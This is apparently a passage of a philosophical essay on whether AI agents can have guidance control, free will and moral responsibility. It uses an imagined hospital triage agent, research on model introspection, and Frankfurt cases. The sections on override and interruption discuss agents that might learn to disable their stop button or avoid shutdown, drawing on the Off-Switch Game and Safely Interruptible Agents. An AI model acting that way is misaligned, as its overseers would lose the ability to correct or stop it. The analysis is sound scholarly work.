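An agent must also accept that it is a fair target of other people's reactions. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that a future robot could deserve blame if it had "machine guilt", a state that plays the same role as human guilt but without the pain. The robot would need to represent that it had acted wrongly and how serious the wrong was, and these representations would have to change how it evaluates similar actions in future. To blame someone is to judge their action wrong and invite them to acknowledge it. The article therefore holds that a robot can deserve blame if it can answer the criticism, say what it did wrong and change.

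A spam filter also changes after a user corrects it, and nobody thinks it accepts blame. The robot in The Gradient's argument differs because it represents the correction as a criticism of something it did. But many people think blame also implies that the wrongdoer deserves it for what she did, whatever good it does. The argument leaves this out, and someone could doubt that a robot deserves anything just because criticism improves it.

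People sometimes blame machines. The Gradient describes an experiment in which participants played a game judged by a robot called Robovie, which insisted that they had found only five items when they had found at least seven. Many were visibly annoyed, and 65% held the robot accountable to some degree, while none said the same of a vending machine. But the experimenters were secretly controlling Robovie, so the participants were blaming the wrong target. People's blame is therefore weak evidence that a machine deserves it, and a machine would be reasoning badly if it concluded from their annoyance alone that it did.

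Mele asked Fischer and Ravizza whether members of an isolated community could be responsible if they had no emotions or reactive attitudes, but cared about one another's welfare and had beliefs about what they ought to do. Fischer and Ravizza answered that it depends on what responsibility means. If it means being a fair target of reactive attitudes, responsible agents must see themselves as fair targets of those attitudes. On the rival "ledger" view, responsibility means being a fair target of moral judgements, so responsible agents need only accept that others may properly judge their actions right or wrong.

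The ledger version would make the condition easier for a system without feelings to meet, though the original may not be as hard as it looks. Someone who has never felt envy can still know that she is a natural target of it. In the same way, a system might understand that a patient has good grounds for resenting it without being able to resent anyone. Merely predicting that the patient will be angry would not be enough, since one can predict a mob's anger and think it completely unfair.

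### What models know about themselves

If a model's statements about itself only repeat what people have written about AI, they aren't based on evidence about that model. Researchers have therefore tested whether models can accurately describe facts about themselves that they could not have learned from text.

In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Betley, Bao and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of a particular behaviour without describing it. In one set of examples, the model always chose a gamble over a safe sum of money. When later asked about its attitude to risk, the model described itself in words such as "bold", while models trained to pick the safe sum described themselves as cautious. This difference is evidence that the models were not only repeating common opinions about AI, since a model doing that would have given the same answer after either kind of training.

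Plunkett and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, came closer to measuring how a model weighs reasons. They trained models to choose between options such as flats or holidays, using randomly generated weights for features such as natural light and quiet. The models' reports of how much each feature mattered to them corresponded to the learned weights, which nobody could have guessed from common sense. Further training in accurate reporting improved their reports, including for kinds of choices that this training hadn't covered.

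Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested whether models notice changes in their internal states. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), he recorded the pattern of activity that goes with a concept, added it to a model's activity while the model was doing something else, and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best-performing models in the test, detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials when he injected it at the most effective place and strength. A detection counted only if the model reported noticing something before it wrote the word, since otherwise it could have inferred the answer from its own output. In 100 control runs with nothing injected, it never claimed to notice anything. Lindsey also checked that the injections didn't just make the model say yes to every question.

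Another of his experiments is closer to a test of ownership. He inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into a model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to say it. Normally the model called the word an accident. But when he also added the concept of bread to the model's activity from before the reply, the model more often accepted the word as intended, and sometimes made up a reason for it. Adding an unrelated concept didn't have this effect. So the model seems to judge whether a word was its own partly from a record of what it was about to do, which is sensible evidence to use, though someone else can forge it.

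Other results suggest that these abilities are patchy. *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025) reports that a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, also named an injected concept 20% of the time, but did badly on multiple-choice or reworded versions of the question. The model could classify an injection's strength into one of four levels with up to 70% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. Song and colleagues (2025) compared 21 open models' answers about grammar and word prediction with the probabilities the models assigned, and found no sign that a model had special access to its own knowledge.

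*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar et al., 2026) again found that open models detected injected concepts at moderate rates and without false alarms. The ability appeared only after the later stages of training. The researchers traced it to internal features that make the model say by default that it notices nothing, and to other features that suppress these when they detect a disturbance. Removing the model's tendency to refuse requests raised the detection rate considerably. A model's statement that it notices nothing may therefore be partly a habit from training, and a poor guide to what the model can detect.

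These experiments test for some things that ownership does not require. People can own their reasoning without knowing how it works, and much of a child's evidence about the effects of her choices is equally available to her parents. A system could also learn what it is like by reading a fair record of its own conduct. The experiments also leave out part of what ownership requires, because a system could know that it is bold with money, or that somebody has injected the idea of bread, without having grounds to think that it is a fair target of blame.

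### Whether "I am responsible" can rest on evidence

In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for Claude, which describes the character it hopes its models will have and is used in training them. Anthropic wants Claude to care about the consequences of its actions and to "take ownership of its behavior and mistakes", as an ethically mature adult would, without excessive anxiety or perfectionism. As a list of beliefs and habits, this is close to what Fischer and Ravizza want parents to teach. Anthropic also acknowledges that training on the document shapes Claude's endorsement of it, so it doesn't treat that endorsement as strong evidence that the document is right.

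We should be cautious when a model says "I am responsible", because a developer could train almost any model to say so by rewarding it. But the origin of a belief doesn't settle whether it now rests on evidence. Parents make children say sorry before they mean it, and most of us first believed that the earth is round because somebody told us. To check whether a belief rests on evidence, we can ask what would happen to it if the evidence were different.

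Suppose the hospital's engineers show two agents 300 records of patients who waited too long, and ask each agent whether it was to blame. In 100 of the records, the agent's own command caused the delay. In another 100, a clerk changed the agent's command afterwards. In the last 100, the agent gave the command, but someone had falsified the file in a way the agent could not have detected. These invented figures show how many times out of 100 each agent accepts the blame for each group.

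| | Own command | Clerk's change | Falsified file |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 97 | 95 | 96 |
| Second agent | 92 | 5 | 11 |

The first agent's apologies are at most polite. The second agent accepts blame when it caused the delay and had a fair chance to avoid it, so its answers follow the evidence. Still, it might have learned only these three types of record, since no finite test can rule that out. The engineers should test it with excuses it hasn't seen, such as an instruction that was ambiguous in Portuguese but clear in English.

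The second agent's results support its particular apologies, but not yet its general view that it is something people may blame. To find out whether this view rests on evidence, the engineers could give the agent credible test results showing that its reasoning about patients has no effect on what it does. If it keeps calling itself responsible in the same words, the claim was probably just a sentence it was trained to produce. If it concludes that it may not have been in control, the claim depends on at least some of the right facts.

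Fischer and Ravizza's account seems circular. On their view, nobody is responsible until she accepts that she is a fair target, so it seems she can't have evidence that she is one before she accepts it. The circle isn't vicious if her evidence concerns the other conditions for responsibility, such as whether her choices have effects and whether she can respond to criticism. Her acceptance then meets the remaining condition.

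A child can easily come to take responsibility for her mechanism because everyone around her rightly expects her to become responsible. An AI system that looks for evidence will find that people disagree about whether anything like it could be responsible, and an honest system might conclude that it doesn't know. Its view would then be based on the evidence, but it wouldn't have accepted that it is a fair target for praise and blame. A system trained to answer confidently that it is a fair target would have accepted this, but not on the basis of the evidence. Being careful about the evidence could therefore prevent a system from owning its mechanism, which suggests that something is wrong with requiring acceptance.

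### Refusing responsibility

Mele objects to the condition with a case where the same problem arises for a person. Phil becomes convinced, after much reflection, that determinism is true and that nobody is ever morally responsible. He thinks responsibility is a useful myth. He still cares about other people's pleasure and pain, and acts accordingly. Since he doesn't see himself as a fair target of the reactive attitudes, Fischer and Ravizza's account implies that he isn't responsible for anything he now does.

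They accept this. In their view, the reactive attitudes are responses to a quality of behaviour they call "self-engagement", which depends on how the agent sees what he is doing. A sailor who knows that his rudder is broken is passive about the direction of his boat, and an addict who knows that his urge is irresistible may be passive about giving in to it. They say Phil is similar because he doesn't see his behaviour as an exercise of freedom. They call this one of the most contentious parts of their view, and perhaps the hardest to argue for, though the philosopher Galen Strawson shares the intuition.

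The comparison with the sailor is not convincing, because the sailor is right about his rudder, but Phil is wrong about himself if Fischer and Ravizza are right about determinism. A closer parallel would be a sailor who has persuaded himself that rudders never work, yet steers around the rocks every morning. If he ran down a swimmer, we would not accept his theory as an excuse.

With AI the result is worse, because a developer can choose what a system believes about itself. Two hospitals might use agents that treat patients in exactly the same way, one trained to accept responsibility and the other to deny it. It would be strange if the second agent lacked control over its decisions for that reason alone. (A hospital manager may accept responsibility for either agent, but that doesn't make the mechanism the agent's own.)

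A weaker condition would avoid both problems by requiring an agent to treat its decisions as its own in practice. The agent would have to consider how its decisions will affect others, answer criticism of them and correct its mistakes, whatever it believes about responsibility in general. Phil meets this condition, and so could a system that is undecided about responsibility in general. Fischer and Ravizza would probably object that this gives up the idea that responsible agents must see themselves as responsible. It does, but it still distinguishes someone who steers a boat from someone who only watches where it goes.

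Taking responsibility may also not be enough for guidance control. Ovenden (2018), in *Guidance control and the anti-akrasia chip*, argues that an agent can act intentionally, through a suitably responsive process for which she has taken responsibility, and still not guide what she does. (Akrasia is acting against one's own better judgement.) To illustrate with an invented case, Ann often watches television when she knows that she should work. She has a chip fitted that detects what she judges best and makes her do it. She understands the chip, approves of it and accepts blame for whatever it leads her to do. One evening she judges that she should work but reaches for the remote control anyway, and the chip makes her walk to her desk.

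The process responds to reasons, because it would have let Ann watch television if she had judged that best, and she has taken responsibility for it. But the chip got her to the desk. Fischer and Ravizza could reply that Ann guides herself by means of the chip, much as a driver guides a car by means of power steering. That reply works better if the chip only strengthens an effort she is already making, whereas here she was making the opposite effort.

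The hospital could easily build the equivalent. Suppose a script reads the agent's notes and moves a patient forward whenever the notes record her danger as a sufficient reason to see her sooner. The agent knows about the script, has good evidence of how it works and accepts blame for the bookings it makes. In one run, the notes record such a reason, but the model issues a command to keep the patient waiting, and the script moves her forward. If the mechanism includes the script, it responds to reasons and the agent has taken responsibility for it, even though the agent chose to keep the patient waiting.

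## Whether a deterministic or randomised system could have done otherwise

Regulative control requires that an agent could have done otherwise, and there is a well-known argument that determinism takes this ability away from everyone. Wright (2022), in *Compatibilist Libertarianism*, gives a short version, which he takes from the philosopher Christian List:

1. Free will requires that more than one course of action is possible for the agent at the time.
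2. If determinism is true, only one is possible.
3. Free will and determinism are therefore incompatible.

Suppose the hospital's agent has just made a patient in danger wait. According to *AI doesn't have free will*, a post on the forum LessWrong, inputs, weights and any random numbers completely determine an AI's output, so if the engineers restore them all, the agent will make her wait again. The agent would have moved her if her file had recorded a greater danger, but this doesn't answer the argument, which is about what was possible with the file it actually had. If human decisions are deterministic too, the argument also applies to people.

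### Where a program's randomness comes from

A language model often gives different answers to the same question. Whether the argument still applies to it depends on what causes the differences.

The model computes a score for each possible next piece of text. The simplest rule, greedy decoding, always takes the piece with the highest score. Engineers usually apply this rule by setting a number called the temperature to zero. Porter (2024), in *Moral Agency in Silico*, used this setting when giving language models moral dilemmas, to keep randomness from affecting their answers. Porter writes that a model set this way "consistently produces the same output" for a given prompt.

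In practice, a language model that always picks the highest-scoring option can still produce different text from the same input. Computers round off as they add, so the order of the additions can change the last digits of a score. A server that handles many people's requests together may add the same numbers in a different order when it is busy. If two options have almost equal scores, this can change which one scores higher, and all the later text may then be different.

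With sampling, the software divides the scores by the temperature, turns the results into probabilities and draws a piece at random. Keshet lists two common refinements. Top-k sampling draws only from the k most probable pieces, and top-p sampling draws only from the smallest group whose combined probability exceeds a threshold. The random numbers usually come from a formula that starts with a number called a seed and produces a long sequence with no obvious pattern. The same seed always gives the same sequence, so the numbers are pseudo-random.

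None of this is indeterministic in the philosopher's sense, which requires that the whole past and the laws of nature leave more than one future open. The seed is part of the past, and so are the other requests on the server, even if the hospital can't see them. To get indeterminism, the engineers would have to take their random numbers from something like radioactive decay, whose timing the laws leave open on the standard interpretation of quantum mechanics.

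### How a reason changes the odds

Suppose the agent has two options, keeping a patient waiting and moving her forward. If waiting scores d more than moving and the temperature is T, then

P(wait) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/T))

If waiting scores 2 more than the alternative for a patient who is in no danger, then at temperature 1 the agent keeps her waiting with probability 1/(1 + e^(−2)), or about 0.88. At temperature 0.5, the same difference counts twice as much, so the probability rises to 1/(1 + e^(−4)), or about 0.98.

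Now suppose another patient is in danger, which reverses the two scores. At temperature 1, the probability of waiting falls from 0.88 to 0.12. The table gives the probability that the agent moves each patient.

| Temperature | No danger | Danger | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| 20 | 0.475 | 0.525 | 0.05 |

At temperature 1, the agent moves about 12 out of 100 patients who are in no danger and about 88 out of 100 who are in danger. The 12 moves are random variation, since nothing in those patients' files counted in favour of moving them. The danger causes the increase from 12 to 88. Changing the temperature changes how often the agent chooses the lower-scoring option, but doesn't change the scores.

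Because the random numbers come from a seed, the engineers can also use the same draw twice, once with the danger in the file and once without. Suppose the software draws a number between 0 and 1 and keeps the patient waiting if the number is below the probability of waiting. With a draw of 0.50, the agent leaves her waiting if she is safe and moves her if she is in danger. With a draw of 0.95 it moves her either way, and with 0.05 it leaves her waiting either way. The danger changes what the agent does for every draw between 0.12 and 0.88, or 76% of draws.

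This comparison is straightforward only for a single choice. When the model writes several sentences, changing one word alters all the later probabilities, so the same random draws no longer correspond to the same choices. The engineers would then have to run the agent many times and compare how often it moves patients.

Testing at temperature zero can hide a reason's effect. If a smaller danger cuts the lead for waiting from 2 to 1, then at temperature 1 the agent moves 27 out of 100 patients instead of 12. At temperature zero it still moves none, and the engineers might wrongly conclude that it gives the smaller danger no weight.

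### Weak reactivity in terms of probability

Sampling makes a single success poor evidence of reactivity, just as it does for receptivity. An agent whose actions don't depend on danger will eventually note that a patient is in danger and then move her by chance. The danger wasn't its reason for moving her, but that run alone wouldn't show this.

It would be too lenient to call a mechanism weakly reactive whenever some recognised reason makes doing otherwise more likely. If danger raised the number of moves from 12 in 100 to 13 in 100, about 12 of the 13 would have happened anyway, and the extra one would be poor evidence of an ability to act on danger.

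A better restatement is that in at least one scenario, a recognised sufficient reason to do otherwise changes the agent's choice on most draws. With two options, this means the reason raises the probability of doing otherwise by more than 0.5. At temperature zero the only possible rise is from 0 to 1, so the restatement gives the same results as the original test. The agent passes at temperature 1, where the rise is 0.76, but fails at temperature 20 unless a far stronger reason would produce a much larger gap between the scores.

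The threshold of one half is a convention. Coates and Swenson, who think responsibility comes in degrees, could use the size of the rise instead.

### Alternatives at the level of the agent

List, whose version of the argument Wright uses, rejects its second premise in *Can AI systems have free will?* (2025). He thinks a system has free will if it acts on something like beliefs and goals, has alternatives to choose from, and has intentions that make the difference to what it does. He argues that determinism need not rule out these alternatives, because what is possible depends on the level at which we describe the system.

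At the level of its circuits, only one thing can happen next. When we explain the system as an agent, we describe it in less detail. We might say that the hospital's agent believes a patient is in danger and cares about both her safety and the order of the queue. Many different circuit states fit that description. If the engineers try 100 seeds at temperature 1, the agent moves her up the queue in about 88 runs and keeps her waiting in about 12, with the same beliefs and goals each time. Both actions are therefore possible given those beliefs and goals. Even at temperature zero, different wordings of the file might give the agent the same beliefs but lead to different actions.

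List prefers the less detailed description because we need it to explain what agents do. To explain someone's vote, we assume that she could choose between parties, compared them and picked one. If we can't explain an AI system well without making the same assumption, that is evidence that it really has alternatives, just as the success of explanations that use gravity is evidence that gravity exists. A thermostat doesn't qualify, because we can explain it well without mentioning choice, and List says the same of a simple chess computer. An agent can still choose when its behaviour is predictable, as List does when he orders the non-alcoholic drink his friends knew he would order.

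Wright accepts that a system can be open at one level and deterministic at another, but he doubts that this is what we ordinarily mean by "could have done otherwise". He imagines a deterministic machine that fires atoms at a slit. A red light comes on if an atom goes through, and a green light comes on if it hits the surface. The outcome is determined by tiny differences that scientists watching the machine can't see. On List's view, after a red light it is still true that the green light could have come on. Wright finds this very hard to maintain once a detector has measured the atom's path and shown that it was always going to pass through.

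The seed plays the same role in the hospital's agent. Once the engineers have read it from a log, "the agent could have moved her" sounds like a claim about other runs. List can answer that the seed belongs to the wrong level of description, and that rerunning a program predicts its action without explaining it. He is right about explanation, but Wright also points out that explaining conduct and justifying blame are different tasks. An anthropologist can explain a ritual without showing that the beliefs behind it are true. Likewise, a theory can explain choices without including everything that blame requires.

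List told Wright in correspondence that agency and responsibility both belong to the agent's level, so we should look for alternatives there. This doesn't answer someone who thinks that blame requires an open future at the physical level. List has identified a useful sense in which a deterministic machine can have alternatives, but he hasn't shown that this is the sense responsibility requires. (He doesn't claim that free will is enough for responsibility, which he thinks also requires a capacity for moral cognition.)

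### Martela on existing agents

Frank Martela, a philosopher and psychologist at Aalto University in Finland, goes further in a 2025 paper, arguing that some agents built on language models already meet List's three conditions and so have "functional free will". Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will* describes the paper, which uses two examples: Voyager, a program that plays the computer game Minecraft, and Spitenik, an imaginary military drone. According to The Debrief, he thinks we need to assume that the latest agents have free will in order to understand and predict them. Functional free will leaves open whether anyone is "truly free", as ZME Science's *Does AI have free will?* explains, so he does not claim to have settled the older debate. List prefers not to call it functional, because the word makes it sound like a lesser kind of free will.

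Voyager's scaffold prompts a language model to suggest the next task, has it write code for the task, and saves the code if it works. This description doesn't mention choice, but it also doesn't explain why the model suggested iron rather than wood. The natural explanation is that Voyager needed iron for a better pickaxe, which attributes a goal and alternatives to it. Martela's argument is therefore stronger than it may look, at least for Voyager. Spitenik doesn't exist, so it can only illustrate what he would say about such a drone.

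Wright's objection is harder for Martela to answer. Even if explaining what Voyager did requires us to assume that it had alternatives, this doesn't show that it could have suggested wood with exactly the same inputs, weights and random draws. *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) raises a related objection, that List's conditions confuse functional autonomy with free will, and warns that developers could use this confusion to shift blame onto their systems. That danger is real, but it isn't evidence that the systems lack free will, and a system's free will wouldn't excuse its developers.

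### Whether sampling is choosing

Keshet argues that the variety in a language model's answers does not come from choice. When the same prompt produces two different answers, the software has drawn twice from a learned distribution, and in his view the model has neither weighed the alternatives nor settled on one. As he puts it, "randomness introduces indeterminacy, not authorship". He says the same about systems that produce several candidate answers and keep the most frequent one, because they count the answers without judging them.

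Keshet is right that giving a thermostat a die to roll wouldn't make it an agent. But the network in the hospital's agent reverses the scores in response to the danger before the software draws any number, and at temperature zero there is no draw. Whether the agent chooses anything therefore depends on how it arrives at the scores. The argument from sampling doesn't settle that, though Keshet also argues separately that language models can't commit themselves to anything.

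Keshet could reply that a language model draws every word of its notes, not just the final decision, so an early draw may decide the outcome. If the notes happen to begin "The queue exists for a reason", the rest may only justify keeping the patient waiting. The engineers could test this by starting the notes with different sentences and letting the model continue. If it moves 95 out of 100 patients in danger up the queue however the notes begin, its reasoning corrects for the early draws. If its decision usually follows the opening sentence, the reasoning only justifies a decision made by chance.

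### The luck objection

The philosopher Peter van Inwagen imagines God returning the universe to the moment before Alice decides whether to lie, and letting it run forward again many times. If her decision is undetermined, she lies in some of the replays and tells the truth in others. Her reasons and character are the same each time, so whether she lies seems to be a matter of chance. It is then hard to see why she should get credit for telling the truth.

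Engineers can run this experiment on software by rerunning an agent with the same file, weights and instructions. At temperature 1, the hospital's agent moves a patient in danger in about 88 of 100 such runs and leaves her waiting in the other 12. Philosophers usually raise the luck objection against libertarians, who think free choices must be undetermined. The objection applies equally to pseudo-random numbers, because the agent has no more control over its seed than over a decaying atom.

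The libertarian Robert Kane replies that a person who is torn between two actions may be trying to do each. Whichever she does, she succeeds in something she was trying to do, for reasons of her own. An agent that weighs danger against booking order might likewise act for a reason whether it moves the patient or keeps her waiting. This is a good answer to the objection that a chancy action can't be the agent's own, but it doesn't show that the agent controlled which action it performed.

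List's condition of causal control doesn't remove the luck either. It requires that the agent would not have acted as it did without its intention, and that with the same intention it would have acted the same way in similar circumstances. If the hospital agent's commands always matched its decisions, it could meet both requirements even if a random draw had settled what it decided.

The odds determine how serious the luck is. At temperature 0.5, the agent leaves only 2 out of 100 endangered patients waiting. If the hospital stays at temperature 1 but runs the agent three times on each file and follows the majority, the figure is about 4, provided the draws are independent. Keshet is right that counting answers isn't judging them, but here counting makes what happens to patients depend more on their danger and less on chance.

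The remaining failures are more like the misses of a good archer who hits seven shots in eight than like the sneeze that makes Sally jerk the steering wheel. The sneeze interrupts Sally's steering, whereas drawing random numbers is part of how the agent normally decides. The archer controls her shooting, though not perfectly, and she still has that control when she misses.

### What follows for each kind of control

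An agent has regulative control only if it could have guided events differently. The mere possibility of a different outcome is not enough, so making a machine more random does not give it regulative control. If the hospital replaced its pseudo-random numbers with numbers from radioactive decay, a different action would be physically possible, but the agent would have no more control over which action occurred.

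Whether a deterministic machine can have regulative control depends on whether List has the right sense of "possible". If he does, a machine whose behaviour we can explain only by treating it as an agent can have this control on the same terms as a person in a deterministic world. If Wright is correct, neither can. Someone who still believes that people have an undetermined power of choice that machines lack would have to explain what makes the use of that power more than luck.

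Guidance control is compatible with determinism because it does not require the ability to do otherwise. It is also compatible with sampling, as long as reasons change the probabilities of the agent's actions enough. At temperature 20, danger changes what happens to only about 5 patients in 100, so an agent with that setting would hardly be guiding its actions by reasons.

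## Standby human override and Frankfurt cases

So far, the claim that responsibility does not require alternatives has rested on the example of Sally and her driving instructor, but Fischer concedes that the car cases don't settle it. The main argument is in Frankfurt's *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969), which disputes the "principle of alternate possibilities", the view that nobody is morally responsible for an action unless they could have avoided it.

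Frankfurt begins with a case in which Jones decides to do something, and someone then threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. If Jones panics, forgets his decision and acts only from fear, we excuse him. But if he would have given in to the threat, yet actually acts on his earlier decision, Frankfurt thinks he is as responsible as if nobody had threatened him. A critic could reply that Jones was still able to defy the threat and accept the penalty, so Frankfurt changes the story.

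In the new version, a man called Black wants Jones to do something but prefers not to show his hand. He waits until Jones is about to make up his mind. If Jones were going to decide on anything else, Black would use hypnosis, say, or manipulate Jones's brain directly, to make him decide and act as Black wishes. Jones decides for his own reasons to do what Black wants, and Black never acts. The argument then runs:

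1. Jones could not have done otherwise.
2. This fact played no part in bringing about his action, since without Black everything would have happened in the same way.
3. If a fact does not help to explain why someone acted, it has no bearing on whether he is responsible.
4. Jones is therefore responsible, and the principle is false.

Fischer defends the third step in *The Irrelevance of Counterfactual Intervention* (2012), but he limits it to whether someone is responsible for anything at all. Someone who breaks a promise for personal gain may know that this is wrong and be unmoved by the knowledge. The knowledge doesn't explain what he did, but it makes him more blameworthy.

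We often excuse people who say they couldn't have done otherwise. Frankfurt's explanation is that we take them to mean they acted only because they couldn't have done otherwise, and not because they really wanted to.

### An operator who never steps in

Suppose an operator, Ruth, wants the hospital's agent to see patients strictly in booking order. She installs a program that monitors the model's internal activity. If the agent were about to decide to move someone forward, the program would alter that activity so that the agent decided to keep the patient waiting. The agent has no information about the program, and its training ended before Ruth arrived. One morning, a patient has a 50% risk of permanent harm. The agent keeps the patient waiting, and Ruth's program does not intervene.

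To test for guidance control, the engineers should switch Ruth's program off before they vary the risk, because it wasn't part of the mechanism that produced the agent's behavior. Suppose that when the risk is 90%, the agent moves 70 of 100 patients with the program off and none with it on. An engineer who saw only the runs with the program on would wrongly conclude that the agent never reacts to danger. The idle program neither gives the agent guidance control nor takes it away.

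This result depends on leaving Ruth's program out of the mechanism. If the whole scaffold were the mechanism, the program would make the agent unresponsive without ever running. In an earlier example, an idle script that moves patients at a risk of 95% made the agent responsive in the same way. Both results count against treating the whole scaffold as the mechanism.

*Frankfurt Enablers and Frankfurt Disablers* challenges the practice of ignoring idle interveners. It describes an intervener who stands ready to help an agent do something. For example, the hospital might have a translation program that starts whenever a note is in Portuguese. It seems natural to say that the agent can handle Portuguese notes even before one arrives. If an idle helper can add to an agent's abilities, an idle blocker might remove some, so we can't simply assume that Jones keeps the abilities that made him responsible.

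*Frankfurt-style cases User Manual* replies that this objection, if it works, affects only an indirect argument against the principle. A direct argument survives even if Black's presence changes what Jones can do. Guidance control also allows a simpler reply, because its test concerns what the process that actually ran can do, and neither the translator nor Ruth's program took part in that process.

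### Four kinds of override

Real overrides often affect what a system does, sometimes without anyone pressing a button. The table shows four ways the same patient might end up waiting.

| Override | Why the patient waits | Does the override help explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Idle | The agent keeps her waiting for its own reasons | No |
| Active | The agent tries to move her and Ruth prevents it | Yes, directly |
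| Expected | The agent predicts that Ruth would object | Yes, as one of the agent's reasons |
| Training-time | Ruth blocked such moves while the agent was learning | Yes, through the agent's weights |

Only the idle override makes a Frankfurt case, because Frankfurt's argument needs an intervener who plays no part in explaining the action.

When Ruth replaces a command, the agent lacks guidance control over the delay because its own mechanism didn't produce it. The agent may still have controlled its original command, and could deserve some credit for trying. The same is true when an automatic filter blocks the command.

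An agent can know about an override without the override being one of its reasons. In Frankfurt's earlier story, Jones knew about the threat and still acted on his own decision. The engineers could test whether expecting an override makes a difference by removing every mention of Ruth from the prompt and seeing whether the agent still keeps the patient waiting.

### When deferring is reasonable

An agent can have a good reason to let someone overrule it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that aims to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

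Let U be the action's value to the human, with 0 for switching off. Acting at once is worth E[U], the average of U weighted by the robot's probabilities. If π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action of value U, the robot's incentive to wait is

Δ = E[π(U)·U] − max{E[U], 0}

A perfectly rational human allows the action only when it does no harm. Waiting is then at least as good as the alternatives, and strictly better if the robot is unsure whether the action would help or harm.

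Suppose the hospital's agent thinks that moving a patient has a 70% chance of doing 10 units of good and a 30% chance of doing 15 units of harm to the people the patient displaces. Moving the patient at once has an expected value of 7 − 4.5 = 2.5. Asking an operator who is always right raises this to 7, because the operator stops every harmful move. If the operator is wrong 20% of the time, asking is worth 4.7, which is still better than acting at once. If the operator is wrong 40% of the time, asking is worth 2.4, so the agent would do slightly better to act without asking.

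Certainty also removes the incentive to ask the operator. If the agent were sure that the move would do 10 units of good, asking the operator who is wrong 20% of the time would be worth only 8. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds, for several models of imperfectly rational humans, that a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain. But uncertainty isn't always enough. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the toddler an off switch.

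When an agent defers in this way, the override helps to explain what it does, so the agent is not in Jones's position. It also differs from someone who gives in to a threat, because it treats the operator's decision as evidence about what would be best, as a nurse might treat a doctor's. This is compatible with guidance control as long as the deference depends on reasons. Engineers could test this by checking whether the agent defers less to an operator with a record of bad decisions. If it defers equally to everyone who can switch it off, it may only be avoiding shutdown.

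The off-switch game also gives an agent a reason to propose actions that it expects to do harm. If the odds are reversed, so that the move has a 30% chance of doing good and a 70% chance of doing harm, acting at once is worth −7.5, but proposing the move to a perfect operator is worth 3. Proposing it to an operator who is wrong 40% of the time is worth −2.4. An agent that overestimates its operator's accuracy will therefore propose harmful moves, and the operator will approve many of them.

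### Interruptions during training

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and then someone has to shut the robot down and bring it in. If we ignore travel time, these interruptions reduce the average reward for an outdoor trip to 0.5, so the robot may learn to stay indoors, although its designers wanted it to fetch boxes. Other robots might learn to disable the button that stops them. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) tests for this with a grid world where the agent can take a longer route to a square that disables its interruption mechanism.

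Orseau and Armstrong's solution is to treat an interruption as a temporary change to the robot's own behaviour, not as part of its surroundings. If π(a) is the probability that the robot's own policy selects action a, the interrupted robot selects it with probability

θI·π_INT(a) + (1 − θI)·π(a)

Here π_INT is a substitute policy, such as stopping at once. The function I is high in situations that call for an interruption, and θ limits how often interruptions take effect. It starts below 1, so that the robot can still explore, and rises towards 1 as the robot learns. The robot is safely interruptible if, despite the interruptions, its own policy approaches the one that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again.

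Whether this happens depends on how the robot learns. Suppose it can earn 10 points from the doorway, but half the time an operator stops it and it earns nothing. Q-learning, a standard method, values the doorway by the best next action, so it uses 10 whether or not the operator steps in. Another method, Sarsa, uses the next action the robot actually takes, including forced ones, so its estimate settles near 5. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible under certain conditions. Sarsa is not safely interruptible, but a simple change makes it so. *AI Safety Gridworlds* groups policy gradient methods with Sarsa. Developers often train language models with related methods, so they can't assume that interruptions during training have no effect on what a model learns.

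If safe interruptibility works, the override used in training does not help explain what the robot later does. An override added after training and never used would then make a genuine Frankfurt case. If safe interruptibility fails, the training override is part of the explanation even when no operator is present.

Being interrupted during training doesn't automatically deprive the agent of guidance control, since parents also interrupt their children, often with good results. Whether the agent has guidance control depends on the mechanism that training produces. If Ruth blocked every move, however great the danger, the agent may have learned to keep everyone waiting regardless, whereas blocking only unjustified moves may have taught it to respond to danger.

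It is sometimes desirable for a robot to learn from interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the designers have given it the right rewards, so it has nothing to learn from being stopped for rain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead assume that nobody can write down the right rewards, so being switched off is valuable evidence of a mistake.

### The flicker of freedom

Black needs some sign of what Jones is about to do. In a footnote, Frankfurt suggests a twitch of the face that has always come before one decision and never before the other. Critics say this leaves Jones an alternative, because he could have shown a different sign. As *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* presents the objection, the alternative may be thin, but the principle requires only that one exist.

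Fischer calls such alternatives "mere flickers of freedom". He questions whether people who think responsibility requires alternatives have a twitch in mind. They presumably mean something like being able to choose the right action, and Jones doesn't choose to twitch. The same reply works for Ruth's program, which would react to a pattern of activity before the agent had decided anything.

If Ruth waited for the finished command and then replaced it, the example wouldn't work. The agent could still have decided to move the patient and issued the command, just as Sally could have tried to turn left, and a decision is much more than a flicker of freedom. An override that checks only finished commands therefore leaves intact whatever ability the system had to decide otherwise, and the system is in a Frankfurt case only with respect to the result.

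### How the intervener knows

David Widerker and Robert Kane raised a harder objection about the link between the sign and the decision. If the sign doesn't determine the decision, Jones can show the sign Black wants and still begin to decide otherwise. If it does, the story assumes determinism, and anyone who thinks determinism rules out responsibility will deny that Jones is responsible.

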